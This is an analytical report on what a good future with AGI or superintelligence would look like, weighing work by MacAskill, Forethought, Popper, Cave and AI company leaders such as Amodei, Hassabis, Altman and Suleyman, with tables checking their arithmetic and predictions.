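# What a good outcome from AGI or superintelligence would look like, and whether the AI safety field has described one

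## What would count as a concrete positive vision

A positive vision of the future with advanced artificial intelligence describes a world worth wanting. Much of the writing on AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, describes worlds to avoid, such as those with human extinction, a takeover by AI systems, or a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. Governments and laboratories can learn from this writing what to prevent, but not what people would do with the future if prevention worked.

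A good outcome is harder to describe than a bad one. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. Nearly everyone would call extinction a catastrophe, whatever they value, but a Benedictine monk and a libertarian programmer may agree on little about what the next thousand years should contain.

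Disagreement about a positive vision can stay hidden until someone asks for detail. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop whose organisers asked participants to picture the world they wanted in ten years. The participants readily agreed on shared prosperity, dignified lives, respect for human rights and a redistribution of power, but some of their proposals for achieving this were in tension with others. Their views were probably closer to begin with than the general public's would be, since they had all come to a workshop on openness in AI.

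Greater wealth would not settle the matter either, because a society can be rich without knowing which moral view is right. On some views, for example, the best future has a vast number of people whose lives are each moderately good, while on others it has far fewer people with excellent lives. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of work by the research group Forethought, argues that a society that chose wrongly between these views could lose most of the achievable value, and that many similar questions also lack a safe answer.

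In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill observes that many of the utopias of fiction and philosophy, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look quite dystopian to modern readers. Plato's rulers pair off the guardian class by a rigged lottery and raise the children in common. MacAskill expects our descendants to find something just as bad in any utopia we design today.

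The question still needs an answer. The forum post *Are there any semi-detailed future scenarios where we win?* gives the example of a sailor who avoids every rock but, not knowing the destination, may still be steering the wrong way. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that people need an inspiring vision and "not just a plan to fight fires".

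### AGI, superintelligence, alignment and lock-in

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, defines it as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a lower threshold, roughly the median person's performance on most such tasks.

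Even at the lower bar, an AGI would differ greatly from an ordinary office worker. Today's systems far outdo most people at some tasks (they can take in several books in seconds) and lag at others, so a system that reaches at least the median at every task will be well above the median at many. A laboratory with one AGI could also copy it perfectly and run as many copies as its computers can hold, each with the same memories.

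Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all cognitive domains. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a system would outperform an entire research field or a large corporation, but would still be subject to the limits of physics and computation.

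Someone describing a society with AGI can imagine a very large, cheap workforce under human managers. If the workforce is superintelligent, it understands more than its managers do, so an author who keeps humans in charge has to explain how they stay in charge.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or humanity intend. Those are different targets, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds others, since the intentions may be those of users or a particular community. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies a less demanding usage, in which a system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. An AI that perfectly obeys a dictator is aligned in that sense. Solving alignment would therefore remove one obstacle to a good future, but people would still need to describe what that future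 would look like.

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a regime, that has become practically impossible to change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates it with a thought experiment in which developers trained advanced AI in the 1960s. The systems would have absorbed moral flaws that many people at the time didn't see as a problem, and might have perpetuated them long afterwards.

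Rulers have long wanted to stay in power permanently, but their supporters have usually failed them in the end. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that it would be much easier to keep AI followers loyal forever than human ones. They add that a world government with no rivals, relying on AI in this way, could keep its founding constitution in force for an extremely long time. If they are right, a mistake in that constitution would matter far more than constitutional mistakes have so far.

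### Benefits, pictures and plans

When people discuss a good future with AI, they tend not to distinguish between a list of benefits, a picture of a society and a plan for reaching that society.

A list of benefits AI might supply, such as cures, clean energy or excellent schooling, leaves open how people would be governed. All of these benefits could arrive in a democracy or under a junta.

A picture of a society shows how people live together. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* gives a short one, which it calls "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth, or beyond it if they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they choose from a wide range of groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war. Earth is an unspoilt natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Because the parts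 have to fit together, a reader can ask where a hundred billion people would live if Earth is also a wilderness, or who would restrain those who do want to harm others.

A plan sets out who does what, and in which order, starting from the present. It covers questions such as which governments sign an agreement, who inspects the data centres, and how taxi drivers support themselves once taxis are automated. Officials might carry out a plan exactly and still produce an outcome nobody wanted, while an appealing picture of the future may be impossible to reach from 2026.

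### Destinations and processes

Visions also differ in whether they specify an end state. A destination vision does, while a process vision describes conditions or procedures meant to lead to good states and leaves those states open. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* draws this distinction, using the term "generator" instead of "process".

A sixteen-year-old who has decided to become a children's doctor in her home town has a destination. She can work backwards from it to the exams she must pass this summer, and at forty she will know whether she got there. Her classmate, who has no idea what he wants to do, is relying on a process when he stays at school because a good education will keep his options open. MacAskill uses the undecided teenager in the Forethought essay to show that people can often recognise a good position long before they know where they want to go from it.

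Both teenagers can go wrong. She may find at thirty that she hates medicine, and he may drift, or discover that the school was preparing him all along for the one career its governors had in mind. A civilisation can go wrong in the same ways, but unlike a thirty-year-old, who can retrain, it cannot change course once it is locked in. Supporters of the two approaches disagree most sharply about closing off alternatives. Someone committed to a destination will accept doing so to secure it, while someone committed to a process regards doing so as the failure.

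A process vision is different from a plan. "Anyone may leave the community they were born into" is a simple process vision because it fixes a standing rule and leaves open how the communities turn out. It doesn't specify who would establish the rule, when, or over whose objections.

### Seven questions

A vision is concrete when a sceptic can disagree with a specific part of it. Two futures can both have all the benefits people usually list and still differ on every point below.

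1. What is an ordinary life like? This means a weekday in the life of someone with no special talent or fortune: what they do, with whom, and why it seems to them worth doing.
2. How does the society share income and resources? Most households today live on somebody's wages. If AI does the work, people need another claim on what it produces, and somebody still owns the land, the power stations and the computers.
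3. Who holds power, and how can others remove them? Power here includes command over the AI systems, which may count for more than any public office.
4. What standing do AI systems have? They might be property. They might also be digital minds, with experiences or interests of their own, in which case someone has to decide whether they can refuse work, own things or vote.
5. How do people correct mistakes? The hard cases are moral errors that nobody has yet recognised as errors, like those of the 1960s.
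6. How do we get there from here? The starting point is the existing set of companies, governments and rivalries.
7. What keeps the arrangement stable? The organisers of the *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, held in Berkeley in May 2026, asked how political systems can adapt "to a world where humans are no longer necessary". Good intentions at the founding are a weak answer if everyone with power later gains by abandoning them.

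Making a society's rules easier to correct also makes them less stable. A constitution that nobody can change preserves its drafters' mistakes as well as their good decisions, but one that any majority can rewrite overnight will not protect a minority for long. Anyone proposing a concrete vision has to choose how difficult the rules should be to change, somewhere between these extremes, and defend that choice.

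The list applies to visions of a process as well as visions of a destination. In a process vision, the answer to the first question, what life is like, can be "whatever people choose", as long as the answers on power, correction and stability explain how people choose and what stops one group from choosing for the rest. A process vision that addresses none of those three points expresses only a hope that things will go well.

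Detailed utopias have been dangerous in the past, but much of the danger came from people who treated the details as final and had the means to impose them. A detailed proposal that its author is willing to revise is safer than a vague one, because critics can find its flaws before anybody acts on it. Detail also gives people more to accept or reject in a vision, without the drawback it has in a forecast, where each added detail makes the forecast less likely to come true.

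### The test applied to one sentence

Take the sentence "AI cures disease and everyone is rich". Hardly anyone would vote against it.

| Question | What the sentence answers | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | Nobody is ill or poor | What people do all day; whether they still grow old and die |
| Income and resources | Everyone has plenty | Who owns the rest; whether a person's income is a wage, a right or a gift |
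| Power | Nothing | Who commands the AI, and whether anyone can dismiss them |
| Standing of AI systems | Nothing | Whether "everyone" includes them |
| Correction of mistakes | Nothing | Who would notice a wrong other than illness or poverty, and what they could do about it |
| The way there | Nothing | Who gets the cures and the money first, and how the others live in the meantime |
| Stability | Nothing | Why those in control would go on providing |

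The two partial answers specify less than they appear to. Suppose AI multiplies the world's output by a thousand, the population stays the same, and the owners of the AI keep 99 per cent of the proceeds. The remaining 1 per cent is still ten times everything the world produces now, so dividing it equally would give each person ten times today's average output per head. "Everyone is rich" would then be true, even though a few hundred people might own nearly everything. Also, no amount of growth increases the supply of positional goods, which are valued because others lack them, such as high rank or the best house on the bay.

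The word "disease" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not include ageing. If it does, the society has to work out how many children people may have and how long a judge or president may serve when none of them retires through frailty. If it doesn't, people still decline and die, only later and of fewer things. An author also can't assume that a clever enough machine would cure ageing. Genewein and colleagues caution that even AI far beyond human level might not be able to do so.

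How good the outcome in the filled rows would be depends partly on what belongs in the blank ones. Suppose each household receives the money as a monthly grant from the company that runs the AI. The company doesn't need the recipients' work, so they can't put pressure on it by striking. If the company also controls the police and the courts, they have little hope of succeeding if they sue or rebel. They stay healthy and rich only as long as the company's directors want them to. The description "healthy and rich" would be equally true of people in a country where the same grant was a constitutional right and voters could replace the directors.

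## The view that avoiding catastrophe is goal enough

Someone who works on AI safety could answer that most of the blanks in that table can wait. On this view, the present generation has to make sure that people are still alive, free and in charge of their own affairs once superintelligence exists, and those people can fill in the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom summarised the view in 2002 in a rule he called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one that avoids an existential catastrophe.

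People who agree on little else can share this goal, because none of them will get the future they want if everyone dies. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) notes that the US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, Americans together should in principle be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut by a tenth of a percentage point the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill sees almost no comparable demand for making the best use of other star systems' resources.

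Survival also has to come first because extinction, unlike a bad tax, can't be reversed. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) calculates that, for a utilitarian who counts future lives equally with present ones, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of the stars by more than ten million years. If delay matters so little by comparison, there is no hurry to decide what the future is for. People who decide later will know more, and they would have AI advisers to find errors in arguments and trace the effects of laws.

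The difficulty with this view is defining "catastrophe". Bostrom's definition includes extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, such as a flawed civilisation that nobody can reform. Judging whether a civilisation is flawed in that way requires some idea of what it could have been, and so of what a good outcome would look like. A shorter list (extinction, AI takeover, permanent dictatorship) avoids this problem but leaves out every other permanent mistake.

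### Amodei's reasons for talking about risks

Amodei opens *Machines of Loving Grace*, his sketch of what AI could do for health, poverty and government, with four reasons why he and Anthropic had said much more about risks than about benefits.

- **Leverage.** Market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, unless the risks derail everything. The risks are not predetermined, so effort spent on them changes more.
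- **The look of propaganda.** An AI company that dwells on the benefits seems to be advertising, or distracting people from the downsides.
- **Grandiosity.** Amodei dislikes hearing public figures talk about the world after AGI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation.
- **Science-fiction baggage.** The few people who discuss radical futures tend to fill them with uploaded minds and space travel. This puts most readers off, and it brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable.

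Only the first of these supports the view that avoiding catastrophe is the right goal. The others are about who should describe a good future and in what tone, and they apply much less to a novelist, a parliament or a church than to the head of an AI company.

The leverage argument is good, but it covers only the list of benefits. Somebody will probably sell cures because they are profitable, but no company makes money by giving the public the power to dismiss its directors. Markets therefore give little reason to expect good answers on who holds power, how people correct mistakes or what standing AI systems have.

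Amodei decided that the four reasons were not enough. Fear motivates people, he writes, but to rise above their squabbles they also need hope and an outcome that leaves everyone better off. He offers no evidence for this, and MacAskill's trillion dollars suggests that the fear of death alone could motivate people a great deal. The point is more convincing for rival governments, because each will want to know what it gains from an agreement.

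### Popper, protopia and the record of utopias

Another defence of negative goals is that positive ones are dangerous. Karl Popper made the classic case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted the utopian engineer, who first decides what the ideal society is and then rebuilds the existing one to match, with the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the most urgent evils and fights them one at a time. The piecemeal engineer does this by changing single institutions, such as unemployment insurance or the courts.

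Popper expected utopian engineering to end in dictatorship because rebuilding a whole society takes strong central rule by a few people. The work disrupts many lives, so the rulers have to ignore or suppress complaints, including reports that the plan is failing. The work also outlasts its founders, and if their successors prefer another ideal, the first generation has suffered for nothing. He also thought that no rational method could settle which ideal is right, so utopians who disagree have only force to fall back on. If a small reform fails, by contrast, it does limited damage and people can learn from it.

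China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, fits this account closely. Local officials, afraid to admit failure, reported record harvests, and the state took grain based on these reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy, Mao dismissed him. Tens of millions of people starved.

Even the utopias that nobody tried to build have aged badly, and Plato's *Republic*, which MacAskill cites in his essay for Forethought, is not the only example. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which gave the genre its name, slaves wear golden chains, and a citizen who twice leaves his district without a permit becomes one of them. (More may not have meant all of it seriously.)

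Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed an alternative called "protopia", a society that gets slightly better each year and has no final form. Kelly grants that new technologies cause almost as many problems as they solve. But a small surplus compounds, so a net gain of 1 per cent a year would make things 2.7 times better in a century.

Popper and Kelly both assume that people can recover from their errors. Popper's reformer tries something, sees that it has failed and tries something else. If AI makes it practically impossible to reverse some early decision, such as who commands the first superintelligence, a mistake in a single institution could be as permanent as a mistake in a blueprint for a whole society. Kelly's compounding has a similar weakness, because one total loss would end it.

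Popper's argument therefore supports at least one positive goal, which is a society where people can criticise their rulers and remove them without bloodshed. He defined democracy this way, and the goal partly answers two of the seven questions, those on power and on correcting mistakes. He also allowed that a piecemeal reformer might have a picture of the perfect society in mind, as long as it did not become the programme.

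### Cave's humble utopianism

Stephen Cave, academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, tries to recover the utopian ideal without the blueprint in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026). The DeepMind Institute published the essay in September 2026. Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started the institute as a platform for ideas about a world with AGI, and it presents its essays as their authors' views, not Google's.

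Cave argues that avoiding apocalypse is not enough, and that if AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. He proposes a pragmatic utopianism based on humility, hope and the lessons of the twentieth century's turmoil. In his proposal, AGI would help establish the conditions for human flourishing.

This partly answers Popper's objection. If the aim is to secure the conditions for flourishing, nobody has to decide what flourishing is before the work starts, and utopians have less to fight about. Humility also makes it easier to abandon a failing plan.

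But Popper was worried about the people who carry out a plan, and its author's humility cannot restrain them. A government could decide that correct beliefs are one of the conditions for flourishing and enforce them. Humility fully addresses Popper's worry only when it is built into institutions, so that steps are small enough to undo and the public can dismiss officials.

Popper might have asked why anyone should call such a programme utopian. One answer is that his reformer starts from evils people already suffer, whereas nobody yet suffers from a bad division of the asteroids or a bad law on digital minds. By the time somebody does, it may be too late to change the division or the law. To get these right beforehand, people need some idea of what they are aiming for.

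### Survival multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill replies to the negative view by treating the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers, Survival and Flourishing. Survival is the chance that we get through this century without ending up in a future worth almost nothing. Flourishing is how good the future will be on average if we do, as a percentage of the best feasible future. He places that best future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

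He illustrates this with 80 per cent for survival and 10 per cent for flourishing, which are close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8 per cent of the best feasible future. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 1 × 0.10 = 0.10, and so would raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10). Ending all the risk multiplies the expected value by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so any increase in flourishing by a quarter is worth as much.

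The comparison depends a good deal on the inputs. The first four rows below use MacAskill's figures. The last row, added for this report, shows the view of someone who is pessimistic about survival but expects survivors to do well.

| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from removing all risk to survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
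| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 50% | 80% | 40 points | 10 points | 0.25 |

The ratio is above one when the survival figure is higher, and therefore closer to its ceiling, than the flourishing figure. It is below one when the survival figure is lower.

MacAskill can cite surveys of AI researchers and forecasters for the survival figure, but the flourishing figure rests on philosophical argument. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, measures a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth 10 per cent of the best one if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best and a 90 per cent chance of near-term extinction. Many people would refuse that gamble if the certain option were a peaceful and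 prosperous world. They therefore value that world at far more than 10 per cent of the best one, and for them the arithmetic might give the opposite result.

A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a world could reach a tiny fraction of the best feasible value and still be vastly better than ours, with real joy and freedom. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, or about their grandchildren, might be content with that.

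MacAskill also argues that the simple product overstates the value of work on survival, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. In his example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The averages are again 10 per cent and 20 per cent. But if someone averts a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is the badly run one, and average flourishing is only 1.9 per cent. Preventing the catastrophe therefore achieves about a fifth of what the simple product implies. The numbers are invented, and MacAskill allows that the correlation could sometimes run the other way.

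A more basic problem is that work on flourishing can have negative goals as well as positive ones. A future counts as survival unless its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a permanent dictatorship worth 1 per cent of the best feasible future would count as survival with poor flourishing, and so would some takeovers by AI. Risks of suffering on an astronomical scale also come under flourishing. Someone could therefore accept all of MacAskill's arithmetic and still spend a whole career preventing disasters. The arithmetic weakens the case for the view that survival is enough, but does much less to weaken the case for a wider negative view that includes preventing tyranny and mass suffering.

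### How narrow the target is

*No Easy Eutopia* argues that even a rich, free society that has come safely through the arrival of superintelligence would probably not achieve most of what is possible. Forethought uses "eutopia" to mean a near-best future, with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future.

The argument starts from the observation that, since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or did something comparably bad, and often even the victims didn't see that it was wrong. On most moral views, something as serious is happening today, though the views differ on what it is. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and Forethought itself to the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms.

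Abundance would not necessarily put such things right. The "common-sense utopia" of the previous section could contain a serious wrong that none of its hundred billion people notices. If they own digital minds as people own software today, and those minds have moral standing, the society may be mistreating most of its members. If every digital mind gets a vote instead, digital minds would soon control the government because they can multiply much faster than people, and on some views almost everything distinctively human would be lost. People could also design beings who live in constant bliss without friendship or knowledge, and theories of wellbeing differ on whether that would be a triumph or a waste.

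Forethought suggests that the value of a future may behave like a product of many factors, so a low score on one makes the whole product low. James Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026) illustrates this with ten factors at 90 per cent each, which multiply to 35 per cent. In Forethought's own toy model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The average product is about 0.03, while a one-in-a-thousand future reaches 0.48, so the average future has less than 7 per cent of the value of an excellent one.

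The model's result depends heavily on multiplying the factors. Averaging the same five factors instead gives the typical future a score of 0.5 and the one-in-a-thousand future about 0.87. The typical future then has more than half the value of the excellent one, so the target is wide. Correlation between the factors would also widen the target, and free, well-governed societies may well do better on many factors at once. Forethought's case therefore depends on moral views in which goods multiply or scale matters a great deal. Forethought argues that most plausible moral views are demanding in some such way, but concedes that this conclusion is not intuitively obvious.

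Another objection is practical. If people are likely to miss so small a target, they might do better to stop aiming for it and improve what is near at hand. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus similarly argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that we understand societies close to our own far better than distant ones, so pursuing a distant ideal can mean giving up improvements we are sure of for one we are guessing at. Much of this is compatible with MacAskill's arithmetic, in which going from 10 to 20 per cent of the best feasible value is worth as much as going from 90 to 100, with no extra value for reaching eutopia. Gaus's point still counts against anyone who would sacrifice nearer gains to pursue the ideal.

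A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. This again gives reason to hope that survivors with AI advisers will work out what is best and do it.

Brobin's summary of the series collects several reasons for doubting that they will. People who start from different moral views, and trust different ways of reflecting on them, may end up further apart. Others may use their advisers only to get what they already want. Today's agreement may also be shallower than it looks: people with very different ultimate values all want health and money, which serve almost any purpose, and they could diverge once technology lets each of them pursue those values directly. And somebody may lock in an answer before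 the reflection is over. Survivors might still choose well, but they can only choose later if people now keep the choice open, and that is already a positive goal. (MacAskill's word for a society in that position is viatopia.)

### Whether anyone can influence flourishing

MacAskill regards tractability as the best argument against his position. Even if flourishing matters more than survival, there may be little anyone can do about it. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for alignment research. But rights for AI systems and rules for deep space need legislation, often in many countries at once. People who profit from AI labour may also resist giving AI systems rights. Some questions will come up only when AI systems do most of the thinking, so early work on them could be wasted. A new field of research takes years to build, and AGI may arrive sooner.

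The supplement to *Better Futures* roughly estimates that poor flourishing is a problem about 100 times larger in scale than survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. Even the least favourable combination of these figures makes work on flourishing ten times more valuable than work on survival. MacAskill nevertheless concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark". That caution seems right, because the supplement calls the neglect figure a guess and the tractability figure the least certain of all.

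MacAskill finds some encouragement in the history of AI safety. A decade ago, work on AI takeover looked hopeless too, and there was almost nowhere to do it. Research and new organisations changed that. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because people who worked on takeover could appeal to the fear of death, and by his own account there is no similar latent demand for flourishing.

A better test is whether anything specific can be done. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) offers a long list of ideas but warns that many may prove misguided or even harmful. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Negotiators could add a clause to any new space treaty that makes claims beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Legislators could write expiry dates into major laws about AI, much as Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution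 to lapse after 19 years.

Expiry dates have at least one precedent. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, did so under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and these took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States. This is decent evidence that governments will accept provisional rules for a new technology, but not that the later rules were better or that anyone can improve the world centuries from now this way.

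Most of these proposals are piecemeal engineering in Popper's sense. Each changes one institution, and several aim to stop anyone from making a choice permanent. Governments could adopt them without agreeing on what the best future would look like. But they would have to agree on which choices to leave open, and a country with a long lead in AI or in space would have reason to refuse.

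## Abundance as the vision: what AI developers have described

The heads of the large AI companies mostly describe a good future as one of abundance, in which AI makes medicine, energy and expertise cheap and plentiful. These writers all run or work for companies that would profit if the public welcomed advanced AI. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the longest and most specific account, covering the first five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He expects many of his details to prove wrong, but he thinks a concrete vision is more useful for discussion than a heavily hedged one.

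### What would slow down a country of geniuses

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work on its own for weeks at a time. Its developers could run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in 2024 he thought it could exist as early as 2026. AI systems have since proved long-unsolved theorems, one of the abilities he lists, but the systems on sale at the end of 2026 do not clearly meet the whole definition.

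A million geniuses would still have to wait for cells to grow. Amodei compares the problem to that of an air force that has run out of planes and gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He asks what would run short in the same way if intelligence were plentiful, and gives five answers:

- the speed of the physical world, including how long experiments take;
- data, which physicists, for example, can't get without bigger particle accelerators;
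- predictability, since nobody can forecast a chaotic system far ahead;
- human laws, habits and suspicions;
- the laws of physics.

Some of these limits would loosen over time. Researchers might learn from cell cultures what they now learn from live animals, or persuade a government to simplify its drug trials.

Economists at Google DeepMind would add coordination to the list. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that the economy changes when AI agents can coordinate with one another, which tests of a single system's skill don't measure. Amodei assumes that his million AI copies can collaborate much as people do. If that proves difficult, progress will be slower than he predicts, even where laboratories and data are plentiful.

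### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's central prediction is that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes that more and better researchers could find such tools at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, so skill seems to matter more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, AI biologists could pursue hundreds at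 once. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, since researchers have to run many experiments in sequence.

Clinical trials are a bottleneck. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. He says approval is faster when a treatment works very well, and cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which were approved in nine months.

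This evidence supports faster discovery better than faster cures. Even the evidence on discovery is weaker than it looks, because scientists who have made one breakthrough attract the money and students to make the next. Ageing is the hardest case, since a trial of a drug that slows it might have to run for decades. Amodei hopes biologists will find reliable markers of ageing, so that a trial could finish in a few years. Without them, nobody could test such drugs fast enough to meet his timetable.

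### Predictions specific enough to check

Amodei gives figures for several of his predictions. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95 per cent or more. He notes that death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, which would eliminate most cancer over a century anyway. At that rate, though, deaths would fall by 87 per cent in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95 per cent, so his prediction requires more than compressing a century of progress at today's pace. Some of the recent fall also happened because people gave up smoking, which better laboratory research can't reproduce.

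Amodei also expects the human lifespan to double, to about 150 years. Life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so he regards another doubling as "on trend". He acknowledges that the first doubling came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, while another would require keeping old people alive longer, but he still relies on the trend. He adds in a footnote that if researchers achieved the doubling within ten years, they might not know by then that they had succeeded.

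His figures for poverty are easier to check. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries' economies grow by 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian countries managed about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. Amodei says that growth of 20 per cent would bring sub-Saharan Africa, with about $2,000 of output per head, to China's present level of roughly $13,000 in five to ten years. With a constant population, that rate would raise the region's output per head to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, so it would need slightly more than ten years, and longer if its population grew.

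He also says that much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current US level of about $75,000. Only countries that start above $12,000 could do that in ten years. India, which starts below $3,000, would end below $19,000, though that would still be an extraordinary improvement in people's lives.

The deadlines for these predictions have not passed. Amodei counts from the arrival of powerful AI, so even if it had arrived on his earliest date, the deadlines would run from 2031 to 2036. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, predicted in late 2025 that "medical superintelligence" would arrive within a few years. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) cites as evidence a Microsoft system that solved 85 per cent of the very hard diagnostic cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20 per cent at best and needed to order many more expensive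 tests.

That is a large advantage, though the cases came from a journal's regular diagnostic challenge, not a working clinic. Diagnosis also depends mostly on knowledge and reasoning, where Amodei's account suggests AI will do well first. Finding a cure and getting it to the patient involve many more of the factors that he expects to slow AI down.

### Mental health, government and work

Amodei expects neuroscience to speed up as much as the rest of biology, and thinks AI could help cure most mental illness. Researchers would develop new drugs, measure and adjust the activity of individual neurons, and apply what they have learned from artificial neural networks to the brain. An AI coach might help people learn better habits. He also hopes people who aren't ill could become less anxious and slower to anger, and have more moments of inspiration, love and peace.

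This is the closest Amodei comes to describing how an ordinary day would feel. It is also hard to check, because no measure of a fulfilling day is equivalent to the cancer death rate. People also disagree about which feelings need treatment. For example, a campaigner may consider it her duty to be angry even if her doctor sees the anger as a symptom.

Amodei is more guarded in the chapter on government. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace in the way he expects it to improve health, and he worries that it will make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of AI chips, keep them from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would also offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support, until the remaining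 rivals were better off accepting the same terms. Within countries, AI might help dissidents organise, help judges apply the law more evenly and tell people which public services they are entitled to. He calls these ideas "somewhat vague".

Amodei separates meaning from money when he discusses work. He thinks people will find meaning much as they do now, mainly through relationships, and he points out that most people already enjoy things they aren't the best at. For example, he will spend a day trying to get faster at biking up a mountain, and he doesn't mind that others are much faster.

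Money is the harder problem. He argues that as long as AI can do only 90 per cent of a job, people will do the other 10 per cent and earn more for it, because each of them will get much more done. But eventually AI will be so capable and cheap that this stops being true. He suggests a large basic income might then be a small part of the answer. He also imagines AI systems running the economy and giving people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding. He says the chapter is short because there are no clear answers.

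### The other developers' pictures

Other company leaders have described the same kind of world more briefly. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told *Wired* in 2025 that AGI should bring an era of "radical abundance" if everything goes well. He reasoned that a few discoveries would unlock many others. If fusion made clean energy almost free, for example, countries could afford to desalinate as much seawater as they liked and would no longer have to compete for fresh water. He also said that people would begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030, a claim that Wilkins (2025) highlighted in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*.

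Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, emphasises how familiar the future will feel. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff towards superintelligence had begun and was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families, playing games and swimming in lakes, while intelligence and energy become wildly abundant. He grants that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but predicts that "we'll all get better stuff". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to reassure readers about a change that will go badly by default. Altman's examples of everyday life also give little idea of what would change, since people already do these things.

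Suleyman wants a "humanist superintelligence" made up mostly of systems built for particular fields, such as medicine or energy, with limits on how far they can act on their own. He also promises an affordable AI companion for everyone who wants one, which would share the mental load of daily life and push back when its user is making a mistake. He predicts cheap and abundant renewable power before 2040.

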